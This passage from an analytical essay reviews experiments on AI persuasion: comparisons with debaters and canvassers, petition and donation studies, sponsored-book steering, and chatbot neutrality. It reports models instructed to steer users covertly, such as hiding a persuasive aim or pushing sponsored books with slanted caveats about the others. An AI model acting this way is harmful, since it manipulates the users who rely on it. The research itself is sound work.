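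The constraint may instead have hurt the AI in ways unrelated to claims. Halving the ordinary AI's 37 claims three times gives about 4.6, the debaters' number. If a claim is equally persuasive from a debater and an AI, the 4.1 pp gap between them works out to about 1.4 points per halving. At that rate, losing 25 claims, from 37 to 12, should have reduced the AI's effect by about 2.2 points, but it fell by 4.2. The other 2 points would then be due to the wait or the cramped messages, and a constraint without those side effects would have left the AI slightly ahead of the debaters.

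Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how human persuaders would compare with AI if both made the same number of claims. Humans did 0.9 percentage points worse than AI when the constrained AI was left out, and 1.4 points better when it was included, with an interval from 0.1 worse to 3.0 better. Neither figure differs reliably from zero, which the researchers take as a sign that the density of facts may account for much of AI's advantage. The second figure is more informative because the constrained AI comes closest to the humans in number of claims. Without it, the analysis mostly compares humans who made few claims with AI that made many, so the estimate depends on extrapolating how each would do with the other's number of claims.

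The number of claims predicts persuasion well across a wide range, from laypeople to the best models, but poorly in the one comparison where humans and AI could write about the same amount. This is a reason to doubt that volume is the whole explanation, and it suggests that the best humans still have some skill at making each claim persuasive that the AI lacked in short messages. However, the AI was following an instruction to lead with information, which may be the wrong way to use 50 words. It also didn't get 20 practice conversations at that length or feedback on which of its short messages had worked.

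### What was left months later

The researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after their conversations. AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, about 15% of its original size. This decline is much steeper than in the 2024 conspiracy dialogues, where the effect did not measurably fade over two months. It continues the pattern from the 2025 political experiments, where about a third of the effect remained after one month.

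The result after half a year also bears on the worry that participants only gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Someone who moved a slider to be agreeable has no obvious reason to give the same answer six months later, when they may not remember which side their partner took, so the remaining 1.9 points are hard to explain as politeness. The 11 points that disappeared may have been real changes of mind that faded as people forgot the arguments or heard better ones, or some of the change may never have been real.

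Participants' wish to please is less likely to distort the comparison with humans. Everyone in the treatment groups answered the same questions from the same researchers after talking with a partner who was plainly trying to persuade them, so this wish should have inflated the debaters' results about as much as the AI's. It could explain the AI's lead only if participants were more eager to please after talking to AI, for instance because its long messages made the desired answer more obvious.

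The decline means that most of the superiority cited for the superhuman-skill explanation, measured soon after the conversations, is short-lived. If AI's entire effect after several months is 1.9 percentage points, it can't still be 4 or 8 points ahead of human persuaders unless their efforts backfired.

### Whether speed and volume count as skill

Commentators interpret the same result differently. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* attributes the AI's win to its range of knowledge and speed of delivery, and predicts that both will keep improving. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls frontier models superhuman at persuasion "on paper". Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, applies a stricter standard, with a scale that runs from the median human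 through the median professional and the best humans to "genuinely superhuman persuasion". The scale covers building relationships and shaping what whole populations pay attention to, as well as winning an argument, so a 14-minute chat about the monarchy tests a small part of it.

Typing speed alone does not seem like persuasive skill. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, including the time they spent reading and thinking. At that pace, one 294-word reply would have taken them more than eight minutes, and a whole conversation at the AI's length would have taken nearly an hour. Participants read several times faster than debaters type, so in text chat the persuader's typing speed limits how much they can say, and a machine has its greatest advantage there.

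The platform also blocked pasting, which kept persuaders from passing off a chatbot's text as their own but forced debaters who had spent up to 16 hours on research to retype every figure they wanted to use. A campaign worker who answers messages for a living would probably have a file of prepared paragraphs and could send 300 words as quickly as any model. Those paragraphs would be less tailored to each person than the AI's replies, so they might not eliminate the 4.1-point gap, but the ban on pasting may account for some of it.

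Speech would also remove most of the difference in throughput. People talk at roughly 150 words a minute, more than four times as fast as the debaters typed, and an AI that spoke much faster than that would be hard to follow. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that humans might do better or worse by voice, on video or in person, where rapport may matter more. But they also cite earlier studies as reasons not to expect a large improvement. Those studies found that political messages persuade only slightly better on video than as text, and that skilled, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

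But the AI can also argue about more issues than any human, and it would keep that advantage even if everyone could type as fast as they think. A person with unlimited time would still need to know 37 relevant things about the two-child benefit cap and pick out the ones that answered an objection they had just heard. When the constraint removed the AI's advantage in typing speed, the AI still matched people who had trained for weeks on ten issues they had chosen themselves. The AI had no such training, and in the 2025 experiments models had argued about 707 issues.

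These abilities support only part of the superhuman-skill explanation. They make AI more persuasive in text than the best available humans, but they don't support the idea that AI has discovered techniques beyond the reach of human persuaders. The debaters could read the AI's instructions and watch it work, and they found that it used a great deal of information. The results are also hard to explain by factual style, because a machine that made 37 points of mixed accuracy would have outperformed a calm, well-informed friend who made five good ones.

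In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Participants in these studies could in principle inspect most of what the AI wrote. But a 14-minute conversation with 37 claims gave them only about 23 seconds per claim to read, think and type their replies.

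## From changed opinions to actions and life outside the study

A person can rate a policy at 60 instead of 47 without doing anything about it. If AI's lead over human experts in changing opinions reflects a general skill at persuasion, the models and techniques that shift ratings most should also be the best at getting people to act. There is less reason to expect this if AI shifts ratings by supplying information, because people often know why they should do something and still don't do it.

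### Signing a real petition

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A model tried to get participants to sign real petitions from campaigning organizations, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. It had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. An active control group discussed topics such as recycling. Conversations averaged about seven minutes.

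Afterward, participants could go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organization and sign. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step. Signing therefore required a little more from people than moving a slider did. The table shows how the conversation affected this and the other actions.

| Action | When | Effect compared with control |
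|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | September 2025 | +12.8 pp |
| Signing the petition | March 2026 | +19.7 pp |
| Donating part of a bonus to the organization | September 2025 | +4.9 pp of the bonus, about 8p |
| Leaving money with the organization instead of switching it to another charity | September 2025 | +11.3 pp |
| Clicking a screen up to 100 times, at 3p a click for the organization | September 2025 | +2.3 clicks |
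| Directing 25p to the organization | March 2026 | +6.1 pp |

The clicking result was not statistically significant without one petition, about child poverty. The larger effect on signing in 2026 doesn't show that newer models are better at getting people to sign, because the researchers had also changed the instructions and some of the petitions.

These effects are large for seven minutes of chat. But the experiments included no human persuaders and no group that only read a description of the petition, so some of the effect may come from spending several minutes thinking about a cause, whoever or whatever brings it up. Hackenburg and colleagues compared their results with earlier experiments on petitions and found that their effects were similar to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, though the earlier experiments differed widely from one another.

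### Different techniques for different ends

In the 2026 experiment, the researchers randomly assigned the models to eight strategies. Seven came from research on persuasion:

- *Emotional activation* arouses sympathy or outrage with vivid descriptions.
- *Implementation intentions* are concrete plans for when, where and how to act.
- *Identity labeling* encourages people to see themselves as someone who acts on their values.
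- *Commitment escalation* moves from agreement on a shared value to a stated intention and then a pledge.
- *Anticipated regret* has people imagine how they would feel if they did nothing.
- *Issue information* gives facts and expert findings about the cause, as in the earlier opinion experiments.
- *Impact efficacy* gives evidence of what one person's action achieves.

The eighth strategy described all of these to the model and let it choose. It increased signing the most, by 23.7 percentage points, followed by implementation intentions (21.2) and commitment escalation (20.6). Issue information increased it the least (16.2). With about 1,000 people per strategy, chance could easily explain the order of the top three.

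Issue information was among the best strategies for changing opinions of the petition. The 2025 experiment had a similar result. The instruction to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other persuasive instructions, but the two increased signing about equally, by 12 and 13 percentage points. Dense information lost its advantage when the aim was action, but even in 2026 it had about four fifths of the average effect of the other strategies.

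The researchers also checked whether the conditions that changed opinions most produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in 2025, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in 2026. The two effects could still be related, because both estimates are imprecise. By the standard formula, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first case and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The eight strategies also differed by only 7.5 pp in their effect on signing, partly by chance, which left little variation to compare with the changes in opinion.

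How much participants felt they had learned correlated with the change in opinion at 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second, but with signing at −0.15 and −0.16.

The most likely explanation is that the conversations changed some people's opinions and led others to sign. Opinions shifted mostly among participants who had not already supported the petition, while the effect on signing was concentrated among those who had. Consider two people who talk to a chatbot about the treatment of mother pigs. One has never thought about it, learns a good deal and becomes mildly sympathetic, but doesn't sign. The other already finds it cruel and learns nothing new, but signs because someone asked. The researchers looked for this pattern after the fact, so it needs confirmation, but they did check that it didn't arise just because supporters had no room to move up the opinion scale.

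This counts against a single general skill that works equally well on opinions and actions. It also limits the factual-style explanation, because people who already agree with a cause don't need more evidence for it, and appeals to emotion or commitment worked at least as well. These experiments give the strongest support for the idea that AI can persuade by techniques other than giving information. However, eight very different approaches produced fairly similar results, so a clear request and several minutes of attention may have mattered more than any of the techniques.

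### Raising money against professional canvassers

The fourth experiment in the June 2026 paper compared AI with human persuaders, which the petition experiments had not done. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers' pay was the same as in the opinion study. Each participant talked by text with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

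Claude had instructions to use the impact-efficacy strategy, which means giving concrete facts about what a donation accomplishes. To take an invented example, Claude might tell someone that 40p pays for a child's rehydration treatment, instead of explaining how many children fall ill. The strategy is meant to counter the thought that one small gift makes no difference.

Compared with an active control group, participants gave 21.3p more of their £1 bonus after talking to Claude and 6.6p more after talking to a canvasser. Claude's lead over the canvasser was 14.7p, with an interval from 11.3p to 18.1p. More people gave something (a difference of 6.0 pp), and those who gave donated 12.9p more on average.

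The difference of 14.7 points is more reliable than the paper abstract's description of this as more than three times as effective. The canvassers' effect could plausibly have been between 1.5 and 11.6 points, so the true ratio might be below two or above ten.

This result extends AI's lead from changing opinions to raising money, but it isn't evidence for skill over information, because Claude was instructed to give information. That information was about the consequences of acting, whereas the weakest strategy in the petition experiments had focused on the issue itself. Facts may help persuade people to act if those facts are relevant to their decision. Speed could also explain Claude's lead, because nobody tested whether it would have kept that lead if it had written as slowly and briefly as the canvassers. The stakes were also low. Participants were deciding what to do with a £1 bonus,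 whereas AppcoUK's donors had given about £36 each of their own money.

To find out how Claude had done it, the researchers asked participants two questions about each of the same seven mechanisms, from emotional activation to impact efficacy. Claude scored higher than the canvassers on all 14 questions. Its largest lead was on implementation intentions (15.0 points), followed by commitment escalation (12.6). Impact efficacy, the strategy it had been using, was only third (10.3).

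Ratings that are higher on every mechanism can't show which one worked, since someone who has just given away 80p may praise the whole conversation because it convinced them. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility. Still, in the petition experiments each strategy generally scored highest on its own mechanism, so participants can tell strategies apart to some extent. Claude may also have helped people make plans without being told to. Only an experiment that randomly assigned Claude different strategies in this setting could show which of them raised the money.

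About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus and asked them again to donate. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this decision, and the difference between them was 1.4 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0. This suggests that the conversation did not turn people into more generous supporters of the charity. That matters less for fundraising than for the theory of persuasion, because the charity keeps the 21p from the first request even if it can't count on getting more later.

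### Choosing a book

Someone who chats about a petition and then sees a form to sign can guess the chatbot's purpose. A shopping assistant can steer people less visibly. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495 titles. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot running one of five recent models. The software randomly marked one book in five as sponsored, without telling most participants, so a person choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

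| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first and described all books neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning beforehand | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide that it was doing so | 40.7% |

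Talking to the chatbot made little difference unless it was instructed to persuade, in which case the difference was very large. Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot without labels reported any bias or steering. The labels had no statistically reliable effect, although the data are also consistent with a reduction of about 12 points.

The sponsored books were selected at random, so they were no better than the others on average, and the models' success can't have come from having the better case. It didn't come from an analytical style either. A word-counting program rated the descriptions of sponsored books as less analytical and more confident than those of other books, and they were 67 words longer. In the opinion experiments, by contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI used fewer emphatic words than human persuaders did, though also fewer hedges.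 Adjusting for these conviction markers did not reduce the AI's lead.

The models praised nearly every sponsored book in superlatives, but the techniques that best predicted a participant's choice were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly and briefly. Tailoring the recommendation to the person came third, and the models rarely made up claims outright. Salvi and colleagues did not assign these techniques at random, so some conversations may have led to both more steering and more compliance. If the techniques did influence choices, they resemble paltering. A customer who hears that one novel is "gripping" and another is "a slow read that divides readers" may hear nothing false and still get a distorted comparison.

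This method depends on advantages that a debater doesn't have. The chatbot controlled which books people saw and how it described each one, and people had come to it for help. A human bookseller with the same control and instructions might have done just as well, but the experiment did not include one.

Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots created real conviction, because participants were about as willing to keep their book instead of taking $1 in cash whether or not a chatbot had persuaded them. The test they chose weakens this inference. Between 61% and 70% of participants in every group took the dollar, though the average book cost $7.40. Most participants evidently did not care much about the book they had chosen, and people are easier to steer when they don't care about a choice. When the researchers then explained the steering, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage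 points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, compared with 1 point among those who had used the search engine.

### Why the effects are hard to find in the world

Signatures, donations and book choices are actions, but the people taking them were all in paid studies. Tadepalli argues that results like these have not carried over outside studies. Every political campaign and intelligence agency can use the models that beat champion debaters. If these models were superhuman persuaders, he would expect their influence to be visible by now, and he finds no evidence of it. He thinks this gap is also a reason for caution about tests of other hard-to-grade abilities, because persuasion is one of the few for which test results can be compared with what happens outside the tests. Linch is more hesitant, concluding that AI "(probably)" does not out-persuade professionals in the real world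 and stressing how little anyone knows about it.

Tadepalli's argument depends on how visible the influence would be. A rough calculation suggests it could be hard to see:

average shift among all voters = share of voters reached × average shift among those reached

Suppose a campaign gets 2% of voters to spend 15 minutes with its chatbot, and the chatbot moves them by 12.9 points, as in the experiments against human experts. Average opinion among all voters moves by 0.02 × 12.9 = 0.26 points. If only 1.9 of the 12.9 points remain some months later, as in those experiments, the shift is 0.04 points. An ordinary poll couldn't detect either shift. The absence of visible effects is therefore good evidence that AI isn't swaying whole electorates, but weak evidence about how much a chatbot persuades the people who talk to it.

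Simon sees reaching people as the main barrier. He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching them, costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods. A model's text costs almost nothing, but the total falls by only a quarter to a half, presumably because the campaign still has to pay to find people and get them to listen.

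The evidence for Simon's other barrier is more mixed. In the experiments, people who opposed a policy often changed their answer after one conversation, but the hard part seems to be making the change last.

Hackenburg and colleagues list further obstacles. Platforms may keep automated accounts out, and people may learn to dismiss arguments they recognize as coming from an AI, though labeling messages as AI-written has not made them less persuasive so far. Messages also differ far more in how many people they reach than in how much they persuade each person. A conversation with four times the effect of an advertisement achieves less overall if it reaches fewer than a quarter as many people.

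The best reply to Tadepalli is therefore that getting people's attention may be the main obstacle, and that once people are listening, persuasion works about as well as the experiments suggest. He comes close to granting this in the subtitle of his essay, which says AIs "can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen". The remaining dispute is partly about what counts as persuasion. Under Linch's broad definition, getting a hearing is a large part of the skill, but the experiments use a narrower definition that excludes it.

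The reply also assumes that people who choose to talk to a campaign's chatbot would respond like people who are paid to. They probably wouldn't, because many of those who choose to are likely to support the cause already. In the petition experiments, such people changed their opinions little but became much more likely to sign. If that holds elsewhere, a successful campaign chatbot would bring in donations and signatures before it had any effect on opinion polls, and someone looking for changed opinions could miss its influence.

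Some chatbots already have people's attention. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) reports that American candidates are trying to influence what general-purpose chatbots tell voters about them. One candidate for a Denver-area transit board found that chatbots did not recognize the race, so he got himself and his opponents listed on the election website Ballotpedia. He didn't need to draw voters into a conversation, because they were already asking the chatbots what was on the ballot.

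## Chatbots that inform without being told to persuade

In most persuasion experiments, researchers tell the chatbot which side to take, which most people who ask a chatbot about politics don't do. Even the plainest instruction in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) was to persuade the participant, without advice on how to do it. Such experiments can't show whether neutrality helps a chatbot persuade, because the chatbot wasn't neutral.

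Neutrality can mean balanced content, a neutral tone, or the listener's belief that the chatbot is impartial. A chatbot can be neutral in some of these senses but not others. For example, it might list five drawbacks of rent control and none of its benefits, in a neutral tone, to a tenant who believes it is impartial.

Researchers have directly tested the roles of evidence and truth by forbidding models to use facts and by having them argue for false theories. They have also changed what people believe about a chatbot's impartiality. Most experiments on tone measured something other than persuasion. The idea that balance makes chatbots persuasive is only an inference.

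### Discussion partners instead of advocates

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) came closer to ordinary use. In the study, 4,088 Americans rated policy proposals from 0 to 10, on subjects such as taxes, voting rules, energy and how chatbots should behave. Three quarters of the participants then discussed their topic with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The rest chatted about travel. The researchers encouraged participants to treat the model as a discussion partner and supplied an editable opening message. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

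About 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. The average participant's rating moved by 0.94 points on American political questions and by 1.30 points on questions about AI. These figures measure movement in either direction, so they aren't equivalent to the 9 or 10 percentage points found in many persuasion experiments. If one person goes from 6 to 7 and another from 6 to 5, the average movement is one point, but average opinion hasn't changed. The figures also include people who simply answer the same question a little differently the second time. Hewitt and colleagues found more change than in the travel group, but they call it modest compared with the effect of models instructed to persuade.

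To judge whether the influence was good, they compared it with earlier deliberative polls on the same 65 proposals. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts. The organizers measure participants' opinions before and after this process. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations, but the travel group showed no such pattern.

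Balanced content could produce this result, but so could a slant toward the same policies among the experts who wrote the briefing material and in the texts used to train the models. Hewitt and colleagues warn that opinions may have moved in the same direction for different reasons.

The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not shrink after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models may tell users what they want to hear more than fellow citizens with opposing views do. If so, the content may have looked balanced across all users while each user got better arguments for what they already thought.

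### Learning from a chatbot or a search engine

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots leave people better informed. They asked 1,147 UK residents to rate true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each participant then used either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) to research two of the four topics, and rated the statements again.

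Researching with a chatbot or a search engine increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones, by about the same amount with either tool. In the statistical model, research widened the gap in belief between true and false statements by 0.26. The chatbots' advantage over search was 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues treat this difference as practically zero because the interval contains the whole range they had defined as negligible, from −0.05 to 0.05. But the usual test of equivalence requires the interval to fit inside the negligible range. The results are therefore consistent with chatbots being about a third less effective than search engines, or about 50% more effective.

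Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports two experiments with nationally representative American samples, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no outside help, and about as much as people who used Google.

These results fit the view that information matters more than a chatbot's manner, since a list of search results isn't courteous or patient. But they concern knowledge, and people can learn a fact without changing their opinion of a policy. Luettgau and colleagues also measured political opinions. After doing their research, participants agreed more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, again by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or web search. So chatbots shifted political opinions without being told to persuade, but apparently no more than ordinary web pages did.

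In a separate experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues compared the standard GPT-4o with two altered versions, one told to support a randomly chosen position and the other told to support whatever the user already believed. Neither changed beliefs measurably more than the standard version did. This is surprising because in the shopping experiment, telling the chatbot to persuade more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book.

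The random choice of position may explain the result. If a chatbot pushes half its users toward a claim and the other half away from it, the two effects largely cancel out in the average. Participants were also looking for facts on a topic, which may have given the model fewer chances to argue.

### Default answers can be one-sided

Before these experiments, researchers had found signs that chatbots could influence people without being told to. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), participants had five exchanges with a model about Joe Biden and Donald Trump, while a control group answered five political questions. The models were not told to favor either candidate. Nearly 20% of Trump's initial supporters became less supportive of him, and 24% of the neutral participants moved to Biden. Biden's supporters hardly changed, and Biden's lead in the sample grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The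 models might have chosen facts that favored Biden or described the candidates differently, or participants might have trusted them as neutral, but the experiment can't separate these possibilities.

Other research suggests that default answers are often unbalanced. In an experiment described in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026), chatbots recommended Danish parties to fictitious voters, whose views came from real candidates' answers to a questionnaire. The chatbots recommended three parties disproportionately often, including the left-wing Red–Green Alliance and the right-wing Liberal Alliance, and some models never recommended certain other parties as a first choice. Answers can also vary with the language of the question. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a finding that Google's Bard answered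 questions about Vladimir Putin in English but declined them in Russian.

An answer can be accurate and still one-sided. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study of chatbots' summaries of historical events. Reading the summaries shifted people's social and political opinions, even though the questions were neutral and the summaries accurate. According to AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, the researchers attribute this to subtle differences in framing that come from biases in the models' training. The effect resembles paltering, except that nobody had told the model to mislead.

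In a University of Washington experiment, participants talked to the ordinary ChatGPT or to a version with hidden instructions to answer like a far-left Democrat or a far-right Republican. The researchers did not warn them that the chatbot might be biased, according to PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions*. In one task, participants gave an opinion on an obscure topic, such as covenant marriage, and in the other they divided a $100 city budget. GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* reports that both slanted versions pulled people toward their side, whatever party those people supported. Democrats, for example, gave more money to public safety after talking to the conservative version.

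This is the most direct of these comparisons between neutral and one-sided chatbots, but telling a model to answer as a radical partisan can change its facts, tone and stated values at once. The obscure topics also made persuasion easier. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, people with moderate views seemed more open to chatbots that argued from political values, while those with more extreme views sometimes became more entrenched.

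None of this evidence suggests that balance makes chatbots persuasive. One-sided chatbots moved people toward their side, while the discussion partners in *DeliberationBench* had a more modest influence, as one would expect if arguments for the two sides partly cancel out. Balance might still help over many conversations by earning trust that makes people more willing to accept later claims, but an experiment with a single conversation can't detect that.

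### How chatbots argue when nobody asks them to

If chatbots give facts and reasons even when no one wants them to persuade, their factual style is closer to a habit than a tactic. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examines 6,000 simulated conversations for persuasive techniques. The questions came from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, and a model played a user who responded in one of 15 ways, such as venting or arguing. Five models answered, with minimal instructions in some conversations and instructions to be as persuasive as possible in others. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labeled the techniques in the answers using a list of 40.

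The table shows how often three of the techniques appeared, with the most popular human replies to the same Reddit posts for comparison. I calculated some of the percentages from the differences the paper reports.

| Technique | Chatbots by default | Chatbots told to persuade | Reddit commenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 69% | 77% | 23% |
| Framing | 34% | 53% | 5% |
| Encouraging the user to reflect | 21% | 4% | 3% |

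The chatbots used logical appeal more than any other technique, whether or not they were told to persuade. Reddit commenters relied more on negative emotion and personal testimony. Telling the chatbots to persuade made them use more framing and almost stop inviting users to think the question through. Their factual style therefore seems to be largely a default, and the instruction to persuade adds selective presentation. The default was different on mental health, where encouragement appeared in 53% of the chatbots' messages, compared with about 20% overall.

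Poungpeth and colleagues found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 chatbot messages, but their list of techniques is so broad that almost any helpful answer would qualify. A chatbot that explains why bread needs time to rise is making a logical appeal. Longer answers also have room for more techniques, which may partly explain the contrast with Reddit, where 63% of the comments contained one. Because a model played the user, the results describe how chatbots write but not whether the messages changed anyone's mind.

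### Changing the tone

Testing the effect of tone means changing how a chatbot says something without changing the substance. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, did this for practical judgments instead of opinions. Their 320 participants used a description to judge either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. All of them saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three quarters also read an explanation in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive wording. The explanations were similar in length and difficulty.

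People followed the AI more often when it explained its prediction, whether the prediction was right or wrong. The style of the explanation had no measurable effect on how often people answered correctly. The test of style was imperfect because the model wrote a new explanation for each style, and the extreme ones contained exaggerated and manipulative language. With 80 people per style, the test could also have missed small effects. Still, the result suggests that giving reasons persuades people even when the reasons support a wrong answer.

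In *Depolarization Through Conversations with AI*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) ran two experiments with 1,035 people in which chatbots argued against the participants' most polarized political views. The chatbots varied in warmth: some were highly receptive to the other person's opinion and practiced active listening, while others did so much less. Talking with a chatbot that disagreed made people's views on the issue less polarized. Hruschka and Appel credit the receptive style with a different effect, a greater reduction in hostility toward other people. A pleasant manner may therefore affect how people feel about their opponents more than what they think about the issue.

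Other evidence also gives little reason to think that a calm, polite tone produces much of the persuasive effect, though it may help avoid offense. In the video conversations between people that Hackenburg and colleagues cited in 2026, non-judgmental listening did not increase persuasion. Rand's unpublished comparison found no difference between a neutral chatbot and an affirming one, and adjusting for conviction markers did not reduce AI's lead over human persuaders. In *DeliberationBench*, participants rated GPT-5 well below the other models on most measures, including how compelling and enjoyable it was, yet it changed their views about as much as the others did.

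### Believing that a machine is impartial

People may accept a chatbot's claims because they think it has no agenda. In a survey of 2,499 British adults after the July 2024 election, Luettgau and colleagues found that about a third of chatbot users had used one to look up politics or current affairs. Of those, 62% considered the chatbots politically neutral. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites research from 2025 that found people resist opposing views less when they come from a chatbot, because they see chatbots as less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading them than human sources.

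A chatbot can seem unbiased even when it argues for one side. In the conspiracy experiments, participants rated the chatbot that argued for a conspiracy theory about as unbiased as the one that argued against it.

Boissin and colleagues found that chatbots persuaded about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. If persuasion depended on people believing that machines are impartial, the chatbots should have persuaded less. But people may see an expert as impartial too, so the experiment rules out a special trust in machines more clearly than it rules out trust in the source.

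Marusich and colleagues cite several studies in which telling people that a text was AI-generated reduced their trust in it. But according to Hackenburg and colleagues, labeling political messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive so far. People can apparently trust a source less and still find its arguments convincing.

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tried to weaken people's belief that a chatbot is impartial. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which was instructed to persuade them of the economists' view without making anything up. Before the conversation, one group saw no message, and another read a general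 notice that AI can be biased. A third group read that the model's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. The fourth read a similar warning and details of Sam Altman's political donations or statements, and saw a photo of him with either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the shorter partisan warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, so the stronger warning reduced persuasion by 28% (interval 16% to 40%). Among people who had firmly held the mistaken view, the share who completely reversed it fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who had seen the stronger warning wrote more to the chatbot and argued back more.

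Given the same instructions, the chatbot persuaded people less when they suspected it of siding with their opponents, but it kept most of its effect. The true loss may be somewhat larger than 28%, because every group talked to the chatbot about the mistaken view, so no group shows how ratings would have changed without a conversation. The experiment selected people who agreed with that view, and some of them would probably have given a lower rating the second time anyway. If that accounts for 0.2 of the 1.20 points, the chatbot itself moved people by 1.00 point, and the stronger warning removed 0.34 of that, or 34%. The warning also did not convince everyone that the model was biased, so a chatbot that people firmly believed to be partisan might lose more of its effect.

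## Experiments that could separate the explanations

Many experiments so far have changed several things at once. The throughput test made the AI's messages shorter, slower and less informative, and the ban on facts also removed reasoning. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change one feature at a time. Five designs could do this, and published studies already come close to parts of them.

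### The same claims from an AI and an expert

Researchers could check 20 claims on each issue and give the same list to an AI and to elite debaters. In each conversation, the persuader would have to make exactly eight claims from the list and no other claims. Message length and pace would be the same for every persuader. The researchers would randomly assign participants to the AI, a debater, a page that shows eight of the claims with no persuader, or an active control group. The persuaders could still choose claims that suit the participant, connect them to the participant's objections and decide how to word them.

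If the AI still changed more minds than the debaters, it would have to be using the same material better, as the superhuman-skill explanation holds. The factual-style explanation predicts a near tie, with the bare list producing much of the persuasive effect. The idea that volume persuades also predicts a tie, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the facts' quality from the effect of their quantity.

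If the debaters tied with the AI, the AI might still have an ability they lack. Part of its ability may be finding a relevant fact on almost any subject within a second, and debaters who had the list wouldn't need to do that. The tie would show only that experts can match the AI once somebody has done their research for them.

Participants might also guess which persuader is the machine. De Wynter and Yuan (2026), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, found that people who knew or suspected that an AI was involved were more critical of its arguments. But that may not make them harder to persuade. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy. Some were told that an expert AI wrote it, some were told that a human policy expert wrote it,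 and some saw no label. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on how much opinions changed. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks* (2025), a chatbot that claimed to be human was as persuasive as one that identified itself as an AI. Both studies hold the content or the model constant and change only who people think the persuader is, so they don't measure skill.

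Hackenburg and colleagues came closer when they coached their debaters, because the debaters could study the AI's replies. But the debaters then had to compose and type their own arguments for new people.

### Truth crossed with the number of claims

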